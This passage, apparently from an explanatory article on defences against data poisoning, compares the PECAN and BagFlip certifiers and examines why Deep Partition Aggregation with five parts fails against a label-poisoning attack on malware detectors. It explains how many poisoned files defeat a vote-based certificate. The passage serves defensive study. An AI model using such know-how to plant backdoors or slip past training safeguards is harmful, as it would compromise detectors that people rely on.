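insertions or deletions, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example with 34 votes against 10, suppose the certifier succeeds for 26 of the leader's votes, eight of the runner-up's and four of the other six. Then 12 members abstain, and the certificate covers (26 − 8 − 12)/2 = 3 changes instead of 12.

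Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with their earlier method, BagFlip, on triggers that change one feature. PECAN had higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a set of features from 800,000 harmless and malicious programs. BagFlip did poorly on CIFAR-10 and EMBER because these datasets can't tolerate much noise in the training data.

PECAN also reduced the success rate of real backdoor attacks. On two classes of CIFAR-10, with 0.2% of the training images poisoned, it cut the rate from 95.5% to 0.9%, but mainly by abstaining. It abstained on 77.3% of the images with triggers and 24.0% of the clean ones, and it classified only 22.9% of the images with triggers correctly. On MNIST, it cut the success rate from 84.9% to 0.5% and classified 80.9% of the images with triggers correctly. However, the tuned setting for MNIST made PECAN identical to plain Deep Partition Aggregation,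 so the inference-time certifier contributed nothing to this result.

### A certificate that is true but too small

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried Deep Partition Aggregation with only five parts. They studied detectors that learn to recognise malware from the verdicts of antivirus programs. Their attack adds files with false verdicts to the training data so that the detector misjudges certain target files. The tests of defences used 60 targets, with 100 poisoned files for each.

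| Source of the training labels | Attack success without a defence | With five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | 97.92% | 88.88% |
| 13 antivirus programs combined | 92.08% | 86.38% |

The figures for the ensemble are averages over the five parts, so the success rate against the vote itself may differ somewhat. Five other defences, which filter out suspicious files, did about as badly.

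These results don't contradict the theorem. With five members, the largest possible lead is 5 to 0, and half of that, rounded down, is two, so the certificate can cover at most two insertions or deletions, or one replacement. With a vote of 4 to 1 it covers one insertion or deletion, and with 3 to 2 it covers none. If a hash spreads 100 poisoned files evenly, each part receives about 20, so every member trains on poisoned data. A certificate for two changes is still true, but it doesn't cover an attack of this size.

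Covering 100 insertions would take at least 200 parts and a unanimous vote. That number is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues used 200 and 400 parts for EMBER. However, the attack on all 60 targets inserts 6,000 files, and the certificate has to allow for all of them affecting the same prediction, which would take at least 12,000 parts. Yang and colleagues had about 169,000 clean training files, so each member would be trained on about 14 of them.

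A different hash might help, because the 100 files for each target are slight variations of one another. Yang and colleagues recommend detecting such near-copies and limiting their number or weight in training. If the hash sent all the near-copies of a file to the same part, 100 of them could change only one vote. But the hash would have to group even near-copies that an attacker had deliberately made to look different, and each one it sent to another part could affect another member.
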